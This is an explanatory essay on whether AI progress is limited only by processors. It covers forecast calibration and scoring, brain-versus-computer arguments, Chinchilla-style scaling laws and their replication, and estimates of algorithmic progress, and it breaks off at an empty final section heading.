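# Is AI Limited Only by Processors? Confidence and Overconfidence in Forecasts of AGI

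## The claim that only processors limit AI, and what confidence in it means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Researchers have been predicting when it will arrive for more than half a century. Another question is how far machines can go beyond the human level once they reach it.

Some people predict that AI will be limited only by the processors it runs on. A popular argument for this compares computers with human brains, which have to fit inside a skull and work through neurons that are much slower than transistors. Computers have neither constraint. The calculation that processors supply is usually called compute, and it is measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system.

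People often make this prediction with great confidence. Whether that confidence is justified depends a lot on which claim they are making, because "only processors limit AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one can give almost no support to another.

### Three versions of the claim

The weak version is that biology sets no barrier at the human level, so AI will not stop improving merely because it has caught up with the best people. A single good example can prove this for a given task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the example of chess. The best chess program reached a rating of 3643 in 2024 on the Elo scale, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected result. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Under the Elo formula, a gap of 761 points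 gives the program an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−761/400)), or 98.8%. Nobody doubts that the program would win, but the exact percentage is uncertain because programs earn such ratings mostly against other programs, while Carlsen earned his against people.

Chess is only one task, and extending the argument to "most cognitive work" requires generalizing across tasks. The report acknowledges that part of its case is "somewhat anecdotal", because it rests on looking for a principled reason why AI should stop at parity with the best people and not finding one.

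The middle version is that more compute raises ability far past the human level. The chess program is that strong, but its rating alone can't establish this version, because better search methods might account for most of the gain. Establishing it would require measuring ability at many different amounts of compute, with the methods held fixed, and finding that ability keeps rising past the human level.

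The shape of that curve determines how much AI would gain from more compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, estimates that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would rise by a factor of ten billion in a decade. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it would also rise ten-billionfold, though it's unclear what that would mean. If each tenfold increase instead adds one step of the same size, ability would rise by ten steps. The report leaves open which of these is nearer the truth. It describes a plateau near human intelligence as unlikely, at least if one counts collectives of AI systems, and says that diminishing returns or hard limits on compute might determine where AI stops improving.

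That estimate of growth in effective compute multiplies three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending on hardware, and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The first two give 3.75. The third comes from people finding better methods, so anyone who uses the estimate in an argument about processors is relying partly on progress in algorithms.

The strong version is that nothing except processors limits ability. This is a universal negative. To support it, somebody has to rule out every other limit, and one counterexample is enough to sink it. Imagine an AI system that has to find out whether a drug prevents a disease which takes five years to appear. If no simulation of the human body is accurate enough to stand in for the trial, the answer takes five years, with one processor or with a billion. Genewein and colleagues include this constraint, which they call "real time",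 in a list of fundamental limits on even a vastly superhuman system. (Some other items on their list, such as the minimum energy it takes to erase a bit of information, are limits on processors themselves. A believer in the strong version can accept those without embarrassment.)

Someone can reject the strong version of the claim, and even think that processors hardly matter, and still expect superhuman AI. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on an online forum, predicts that the existing internet will be more than enough data to train an AI up to superhuman levels, and that the supply of compute and data will not limit progress much. On that view, progress depends mainly on algorithms.

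### A ceiling and a date

The strong version is a claim about the highest level of ability that AI could reach, while "AGI by 2030" is a claim about a date, and someone can be sure of one and quite unsure of the other. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superhuman AI, answers "Very smart", argues from what the laws of physics permit, and gives no year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes in one section that human ability is not a ceiling for AI, and in the next that the timeline is uncertain, with a broad range of dates plausible, including some before the end of this decade.

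The two questions can also involve very different timescales. The same report cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of the limits of the "ultimate laptop". If the power of computers doubled every 18 months, they would reach those limits by about 2250. The report predicts that this ceiling on processors, though real, will have no meaningful effect on when AGI arrives.

How much should confidence about the ceiling add to confidence about the date? The probability of AGI by 2030 breaks into two factors:

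P(AGI by 2030) = P(the ceiling is at least as high as AGI) × P(AGI by 2030, if the ceiling is that high)

If someone puts the first factor at 80% and the second at 20%, the product is 16%. If an argument about the ceiling then convinces them to raise the first factor to 99%, the product becomes 19.8%, a gain of less than four percentage points. A much more modest claim than the strong version would produce the same gain, because AGI only requires that the ceiling not be below the human level.

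In practice, confidence has a further effect, through the second factor. If processors are the only limit, then AGI arrives when there are enough of them, and hardware trends are smooth enough to extrapolate in a straight line. Other sources of delay, such as a missing algorithm or slow experiments, drop out of the calculation, so the range of plausible years narrows.

The statistician I. J. Good made a forecast of this kind in 1970. He took an existing estimate of the number of neurons in the brain, assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking, and projected an "intelligent machine" comparable to a human for 1993, give or take ten years. Components did keep shrinking, but no such machine existed by 2003. The forecast probably failed because Good treated hardware as the whole problem, which is roughly what a forecaster who accepts the strong version would be inclined to do.

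The same thing can happen to skeptics. Someone who is certain that present methods are severely limited will tend to give AGI a near-zero chance of arriving at any early date, and those estimates are only as good as the argument that the methods are limited.

### Credence, calibration and overconfidence

A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim. Replacing "I'm confident" with a number lets others score the claim afterwards. Forecasters mostly use two scores.

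The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. The same forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the score is ln 0.2 = −1.61, because the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 20%.

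| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The two scores treat near-certain forecasts differently. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, but a forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Anyone who describes a date for AGI, or the impossibility of AGI, as certain risks a logarithmic score that no later forecasts could make up for.

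Both scores reward honest forecasts. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the average Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when p equals q.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Overconfidence is a form of miscalibration in which probabilities are more extreme, or ranges narrower, than the forecaster's knowledge supports. If a forecaster gives 90% to events that happen 70% of the time, the average Brier score, by the formula above, is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. Someone who knew nothing could get the same score by always saying 50%. The forecaster's average logarithmic score is −0.76, which is worse than the −0.69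 from always saying 50%.

Whether a high probability is overconfident depends on what backs it up. Good calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who forecasts the long-run average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated, but their forecasts will be little help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

Forecasters usually give a range for quantities such as years. A 90% interval is a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. A forecast of "AGI between 2029 and 2060, with 90% confidence" typically leaves a 5% chance that AGI arrives earlier and a 5% chance that it arrives later or never. If a person gives 90% intervals for a hundred different questions and only sixty contain the answer, the intervals were too narrow.

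The hundred questions are essential because a single outcome cannot measure anyone's calibration. Any single forecast other than 0% or 100% is compatible with whatever happens, so if someone gives an event 90% and it doesn't occur, this may have been the one time in ten. Ten forecasts are still too few to tell us much. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events will see seven or fewer of them happen about 7% of the time. With a hundred such forecasts, the chance of seventy or fewer happening is less than one in a million. One outcome is still enough to calculate a score, and it can shift the odds between two rival forecasters.

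### Why nobody has a record on AGI

AGI is a very poor subject for this procedure, for reasons that Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give in a chapter on validation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Their report comes from the American research organisation RAND, and they say that language models wrote most of the prose while the researchers directed and checked it. The main problem is that AGI is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote in early 2026, so nobody has a track record of predicting it.

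Collecting more AGI forecasts helps less than one might hope. If ten thousand people each give a probability for AGI by 2030, all ten thousand scores will depend on one event.

People might also disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, writes that the term has become "something of a Rorschach test" and defines it himself as an artificial scientist. Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Sarma and colleagues require a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. One system could easily meet the median-human standard years before another meets the rest. Wording also greatly affects forecasts. In a 2023 survey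 of AI researchers, the median year for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years before the median for full automation of labour.

Progress towards AGI is hard to judge for a related reason. AI ability is uneven, and as Sarma and colleagues observe, a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. They also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it affects society. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 might therefore both be right.

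Forecasting platforms deal with the vagueness by writing down checkable criteria. These criteria cover less than most people mean by AGI and are therefore easier to meet, so Sarma and colleagues suspect that the platforms' dates are too early as forecasts of AGI in the broader sense.

A good record on other questions does not guarantee that a forecaster will be well calibrated about AGI. Metaculus, a site that pools predictions from many users, has a well-calibrated community forecast across its resolved questions, but most of those questions are short-range and sharply defined. Sarma and colleagues contrast a question of this kind, whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by 2025, with the question of when systems will reach human-level general intelligence.

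They cite a forecasting tournament in support, in which superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. The disagreement shows that at least one group was badly off, but not that the superforecasters were, so it leaves open whether their skill carried over to AI. AI researchers know the subject but mostly haven't been tested as forecasters, while superforecasters are in the opposite position, and Sarma and colleagues know of no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

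## Why machines might escape the limits of the brain

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, so confidence about its ceiling has to come from arguments. The most common is the comparison between computers and brains.

The best-known list of the brain's constraints is in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI far more capable than people. It gives ten advantages that digital minds should have, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

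### What constrains a brain

A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on the energy the body can supply. The human brain has a volume of about 1.5 litres, uses about 20 watts and contains somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons. Computer hardware can fill a warehouse, and its owner can add more. Bostrom thinks modest changes in brain size and wiring can matter enormously, because human brains are only about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains. He also notes that sperm whales have brains five times the size of ours, which suggests that wiring accounts for much of the difference in ability.

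Neurons are also slow. They fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so brains have to do most of their work in parallel. Brains tire after a few hours and start to decay after a few decades. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, lists boredom, procrastination and burnout as further human weaknesses, which the designers of an AGI might leave out.

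Finally, digital minds could be copied and edited, unlike brains. A child typically needs two or three decades before it can do productive work, whereas copying a digital mind requires only the hardware to run it. Copies could also pool what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronizing their databases, so that each one has whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. His example of editing is a researcher adding neurons to one region of a brain simulated in software to see what happens.

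Sotala points out that the advantages of editing a digital mind depend on how easily people, or the AI itself, can understand and modify it. If intelligence turns out to be a large collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving a mind might be slow and difficult. Today, anyone who has the file can copy a trained neural network exactly, but engineers mostly can't read its billions of parameters and rewrite a chosen skill by hand.

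### A comparison of signal speeds

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Compare a signal crossing 10 cm of brain with one crossing a data centre 1 km wide:

- brain: 0.1 m ÷ 120 m/s ≈ 0.8 milliseconds
- data centre: 1 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 5 microseconds

The signal in the data centre goes 10,000 times as far in less than a hundredth of the time. (Real networks add delays in switches and other equipment, and many nerve fibres are much slower than 120 m/s.)

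Faster signals are less of an advantage than they look, because processors are faster too and have to wait for the signals. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the physical limits on planet-sized computers, notes that the faster a system computes, the longer delays seem from the inside. In the 5 microseconds a signal takes to cross the data centre, a 2 GHz processor completes 10,000 cycles. A neuron at its peak rate fires once every 5 milliseconds, and a nerve signal crosses the 10 cm in about a sixth of that time. Relative to the speed of its parts, the data centre is far more spread out than the brain.

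Bostrom uses signal speed to calculate how large a thinking machine could be. If a signal has to make a round trip between any two parts within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain has to stay below about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. But 0.11 cubic metres is about seventy times the volume of a human brain, so by this calculation something other than signal speed must have kept our brains small, such as the skull or the energy supply.

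*How smart could a superintelligence get?* assumes that doing the work of one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another. Transistors are about ten million times faster than neurons, so a digital mind would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The supplement describes this as an illustration of what is physically possible, once people have worked out which computations to run.

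There is also a problem with getting this speed from large numbers of processors. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a program can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it 19.6 times faster, and even a billion can't make it more than 20 times faster. Sotala adds that people often use extra processors to work on larger problems, where the serial part matters less. For a digital mind, that might mean considering more things at once without thinking any faster.

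None of this shows that the machine is running a good algorithm. A program that uses the wrong method will get the wrong answer however fast the processor is. The right method can matter more than the processor, and Sotala gives an example from a report by the US President's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a benchmark problem in production planning improved by a factor of 43 million. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

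### Moravec and Kurzweil's dates

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both used the comparison with brains to forecast when AGI would arrive. They estimated how much calculation a brain does, then extended the trend in the price of computing to find when that much calculation would be cheap.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, because researchers understand the retina's function fairly well. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful calculation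 per cubic centimetre as the retina.

Moravec changed this estimate several times, as he recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). Kurzweil uses a higher figure in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

| Estimate | Operations per second | Basis | Hardware expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
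| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | 2020s, in cheap machines |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Simulating what each brain region does | About 2023, for $1,000 |

Kurzweil also gives 10¹⁹ for a more detailed simulation of every neuron and connection. That is 100,000 times Moravec's figure from 1998, which sounds like a devastating disagreement. It matters much less for the date. Kurzweil thought that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, and at that rate a factor of 100,000 takes about 17 years. So a forecaster can be badly wrong about the brain and still get a roughly correct date for the hardware, as long as the trend holds. (Later forecasters built much more elaborate models on brain-size estimates like these.)

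To get from a date for the hardware to a date for AGI, forecasters must also make an assumption about software. Moravec argued that AI performance had kept pace with the hardware available to researchers. In computer vision, for example, a million instructions per second had been enough to follow a white line, and a hundred million to follow a road. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought instead that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field was missing theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

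In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008), Kurzweil describes processing power as necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence and says that software matters more. He expected people to have largely mastered that software by 2029, mainly by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He also expected scanning to improve along with computing power, so his date for the software depended on hardware trends too.

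McCarthy's position still has defenders. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. His estimate assumes a few years of work to make the system more efficient, and it doesn't cover training. Byrnes is also "quite confident" that building such a system requires important new ideas. If he is right on both counts, processors are no longer the main obstacle.

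### Deutsch's argument from universality

In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist argues that an AGI could think about everything that people can, and nothing more. He reaches his conclusion about hardware without comparing speeds.

Deutsch's argument begins with universality. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch says that brains are universal in this sense, so hardware can limit people only through speed and memory. People could increase both by using whatever technology made an AGI fast.

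That leaves the possibility that an AGI could grasp ideas that people inherently can't. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, computers can supply it. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and guesses that any true AI would be one too.

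Universality determines which programs a computer can run, but it does not determine how long they take. Moravec estimates that a person doing general-purpose calculation by hand performs less than one instruction per second. Even at one instruction per second, a person would need about three million years to imitate one second of a computer with the power he attributes to the brain. Two minds that differ only in speed and memory can therefore differ in almost everything they accomplish.

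It also doesn't supply the right program. Deutsch mentions the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, and concedes that some cases would take longer to solve than the universe will last. With 40 cities there are about 10⁴⁶ possible routes. A computer checking 10¹⁸ routes a second would need more than 20 billion times the age of the universe. But a more efficient method, published in 1962, needs only about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps for 40 cities. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the same computer would finish in about two milliseconds, if its memory could keep up.

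The same difficulty applies to finding a program for superhuman intelligence. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, whose objection Haggstrom (2015) discusses, accepts that such a program probably exists among all possible programs, but somebody still has to find it. There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of 1,000 bits, and a real program would be much longer. Sotala cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. Running since the beginning of the universe, that computer would have performed fewer than 10⁶⁸ operations, so blind search is hopeless. A guided search could still work, since evolution produced the human brain without trying every possibility, but it can succeed or fail for reasons that have nothing to do with processors.

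Several participants in the discussion of Deutsch's book also object that running a program isn't the same as understanding it. One says that with enough paper and time he could compute an enormous number by following rules and still not understand the result. Deutsch can answer that his case for universal explainers doesn't depend on computation alone. But it then depends on the claim that people can understand anything that has an explanation, which is hard to test because no human could offer a counterexample that no human can think of.

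### Is the brain already near a limit?

All these arguments assume that machines can far outperform the brain, which some people doubt, at least where energy is concerned. The brain runs on about 20 watts. By one rough comparison, a modern graphics processor matches the brain in arithmetic per second but draws about thirty times the power and has perhaps a thousandth of the memory. A network the size of a brain would then need about a thousand of these chips. Because the chips spend so much of their time moving data, they could run about a thousand copies of the network at human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster. That is a serious problem for the estimate that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people, at least on present hardware.

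The usual reply is that data centres can use far more power than brains. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. The thousand chips in the example would draw about 600 kilowatts, which costs $60 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 6 cents an hour per copy if a thousand copies share the chips. The chips would cost much more than the electricity, but inefficiency alone probably wouldn't prevent AGI. It would matter more once people wanted billions of copies and had to build power stations to run them.

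Efficiency also depends on how well a system uses its operations, as well as on the energy each one takes. Byrnes describes two schools of thought. One expects AI to become far more efficient than the brain, because evolution hardly selected for skills like writing computer code. The other expects AI to remain much less efficient for a long time, because evolution had so long to tune the brain's machinery. He mostly rejects the second view but isn't very sympathetic to the first, and guesses that dropping irrelevant functions such as smell might save a factor of two. He thinks the difference between neurons and silicon could matter more. For example, he suggests that the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals, so a machine with fast signals might not need one.

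### How far the arguments reach

The biological argument strongly supports the weak version of the claim, because machines don't have the skulls and slow neurons that constrain brains. Something else could limit both, such as the unpredictability of the world, but Sotala sensibly points out in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that a limit on prediction doesn't imply that people are already close to it. Even if the brain is near the limit of energy efficiency, going beyond the human level would only take more energy.

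The support for the middle version is conditional. If somebody already had a program as capable as a good scientist, more processors could run more copies of it, and a million copies that worked tirelessly and shared what they learned would probably achieve far more than any one person could. Whether more processors would also make each copy better at hard problems is an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute. Deutsch would accept that more processors make a machine faster, but deny that speed could ever lead to a kind of thought that people are incapable of.

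I see no route from any of these arguments to the strong version.

None of these arguments requires AI to be limited only by processors, and half of Bostrom's list concerns software. Deutsch comes closest to that claim, because he thinks that hardware contributes only speed and memory. But he attributes most differences in people's abilities to their software. His example is an acquaintance whose brain is capable of learning Mandarin and who would like to speak it, but never will because he doesn't want to go through the process of learning it. Two minds with identical processors could differ in the same way.

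## What more processors buy

Most experiments on how ability grows with compute use language models, the AI systems that learn by predicting text.

### A formula for prediction error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the logarithmic score with the sign flipped, so lower is better.

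The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the irreducible error, which even a perfect predictor would make because text is partly unpredictable.
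- A and a set the size of the penalty for having a finite model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for having finite data.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937. More compute can reduce only the last two terms, so the reducible error is 0.247.

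### Ten times the compute

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget C means a trade-off between a larger model (N) and more text (D). Loss is lowest when N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Both reducible terms in the formula then shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the fitted values, ab/(a+b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154, so ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.154), or 70%, of the reducible error.

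Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as C^(−0.050), where C is compute, so ten times the compute reduces loss to 89% of its previous value. Halving the error would take about a million times the compute under Kaplan's exponent and about 90 times under Hoffmann's 2022 exponent.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, because Kaplan's law has no irreducible term, so the whole loss counts as reducible. The order reverses for total loss. Ten times the compute cuts it by 11% under Kaplan's law but only 4% under Hoffmann's, where Chinchilla's loss would fall from 1.937 to 1.863. Kaplan and colleagues didn't think their law could hold forever, and wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

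Both laws have diminishing returns. Under Hoffmann's formula, three successive tenfold increases would lower Chinchilla's loss by 0.074, 0.052 and 0.036.

The two teams also disagreed about how to use additional compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. The later team attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's use of the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small.

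The test was a model called Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. So for a couple of years developers had been getting less out of their processors than they could have, because they were following the wrong formula.

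### An interval fifty times too narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for N in three ways. Two gave 0.50 and 0.49. The third, which used the formula above, gave an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the third estimate. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour. Their estimate was 0.513, which is outside the published interval by more than fifty times that interval's width. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, roughly fifty times wider than the published one. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, matching the published width would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues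 probably had fewer than 500.

The cause was a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have summed them. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped searching too early. To get the interval, the original team had refitted the formula to many random samples of their data. The program stopped early on those too, when the parameters had barely moved from their starting values, so every sample gave nearly the same answer. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

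Besiroglu and colleagues support the main recommendation. They find that about 20 training tokens per parameter is best, which is the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the faulty fit implied 70. Their exponents (0.348 and 0.366) are slightly more favourable to compute, with ten times as much leaving 66% of the reducible error. But they put the irreducible error at 1.82 instead of 1.69, which leaves Chinchilla with a reducible error of only 0.157, more than a third less than the published values give. Anyone who used the original formula to estimate how much improvement was left would have got a precise-looking figure that was much too high.

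The shape of the formula is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with an alternative that fits the same data. In one comparison, the alternative's errors in far extrapolation were about a sixth as large. In another, the two formulas had nearly equal errors.

### From prediction error to ability

Nobody knows a rule for predicting a model's general ability from its loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a mathematical proof, a comma counts as much as the token the argument depends on, so two models with the same loss could differ a lot in mathematical ability.

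Small improvements can also have large or negligible effects, depending on the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%. If the model can notice and fix its mistakes, the difference might be much smaller. Even a loss equal to E wouldn't establish superhuman ability, because a perfect predictor of human text would predict people's mistakes along with their insights. This is a further problem for the middle version of the claim, that more compute will raise ability far above human level.

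*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares compute directly with test scores, rather than with loss, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, and a score of 90% to 95%.

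Their results at the frontier are the best recent evidence for the importance of processors. Compute explained 77% of the best early model's performance and 88% of the best late model's performance. The top models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

Across all 809 models, though, compute explained only 32% of the differences. Even among models from the same developer, and after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much out of their compute as those at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times as much. An exam with a top mark also can't tell us how far compute carries ability past people. (The length of task that a system can complete has no top mark, but it has measurement problems of its own.)

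### A better model with less compute

The best late model in that dataset was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), its successor, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train and was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

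A change of method explains this. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text (pre-training) and then train it further on particular skills (post-training). Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to teach models to reason at length before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older post-training.

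Someone who thinks progress depends on processors can reasonably reply that these figures cover only the final training run, and that the experiments developers run to find new methods also use compute. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to apply the new methods at a larger scale.

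If processors matter because people use them to look for better methods, then compute is still important, but its relation to ability isn't simple. Progress would also depend on what methods there are to find and how good people are at finding them.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure improvements in methods by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same performance. The estimates vary enormously.

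*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses newer models and gets 16 or 60 times a year, depending on how one combines the trends at different levels of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the literature, finds error bars from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and offers 10 as a guess.

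| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| MIRI, measured | Cheapest model to reach a given level, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | – |
| MIRI, expected for the following year | Same | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | All training compute | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

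These numbers partly measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level that some model has already reached, which a developer can do by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. This method doesn't help a developer at the frontier, who has no better model to copy.

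These differences greatly affect forecasts. Genewein and colleagues assumed an annual factor of 3 when they estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. With a factor of 60, the same calculation gives 225-fold growth a year. Over five years, a factor of 3 compounds to 243 and a factor of 60 to nearly 800 million.

Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than algorithms, according to the Epoch post. At a gain of 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, which seems like too much for two fairly similar designs.

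Some of the gain from better methods also depends on having the processors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute to the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, to the Transformer. The Transformer's advantage is much smaller with small amounts of compute. Epoch AI reports a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. The largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the figure for 2023 is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. If the extrapolation holds, better hardware and better methods each increase the benefit of the other. Someone with 2023's processors and only LSTMs would have had a much worse model, and so would someone with a Transformer and a 1990s computer.

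### One model, two scores

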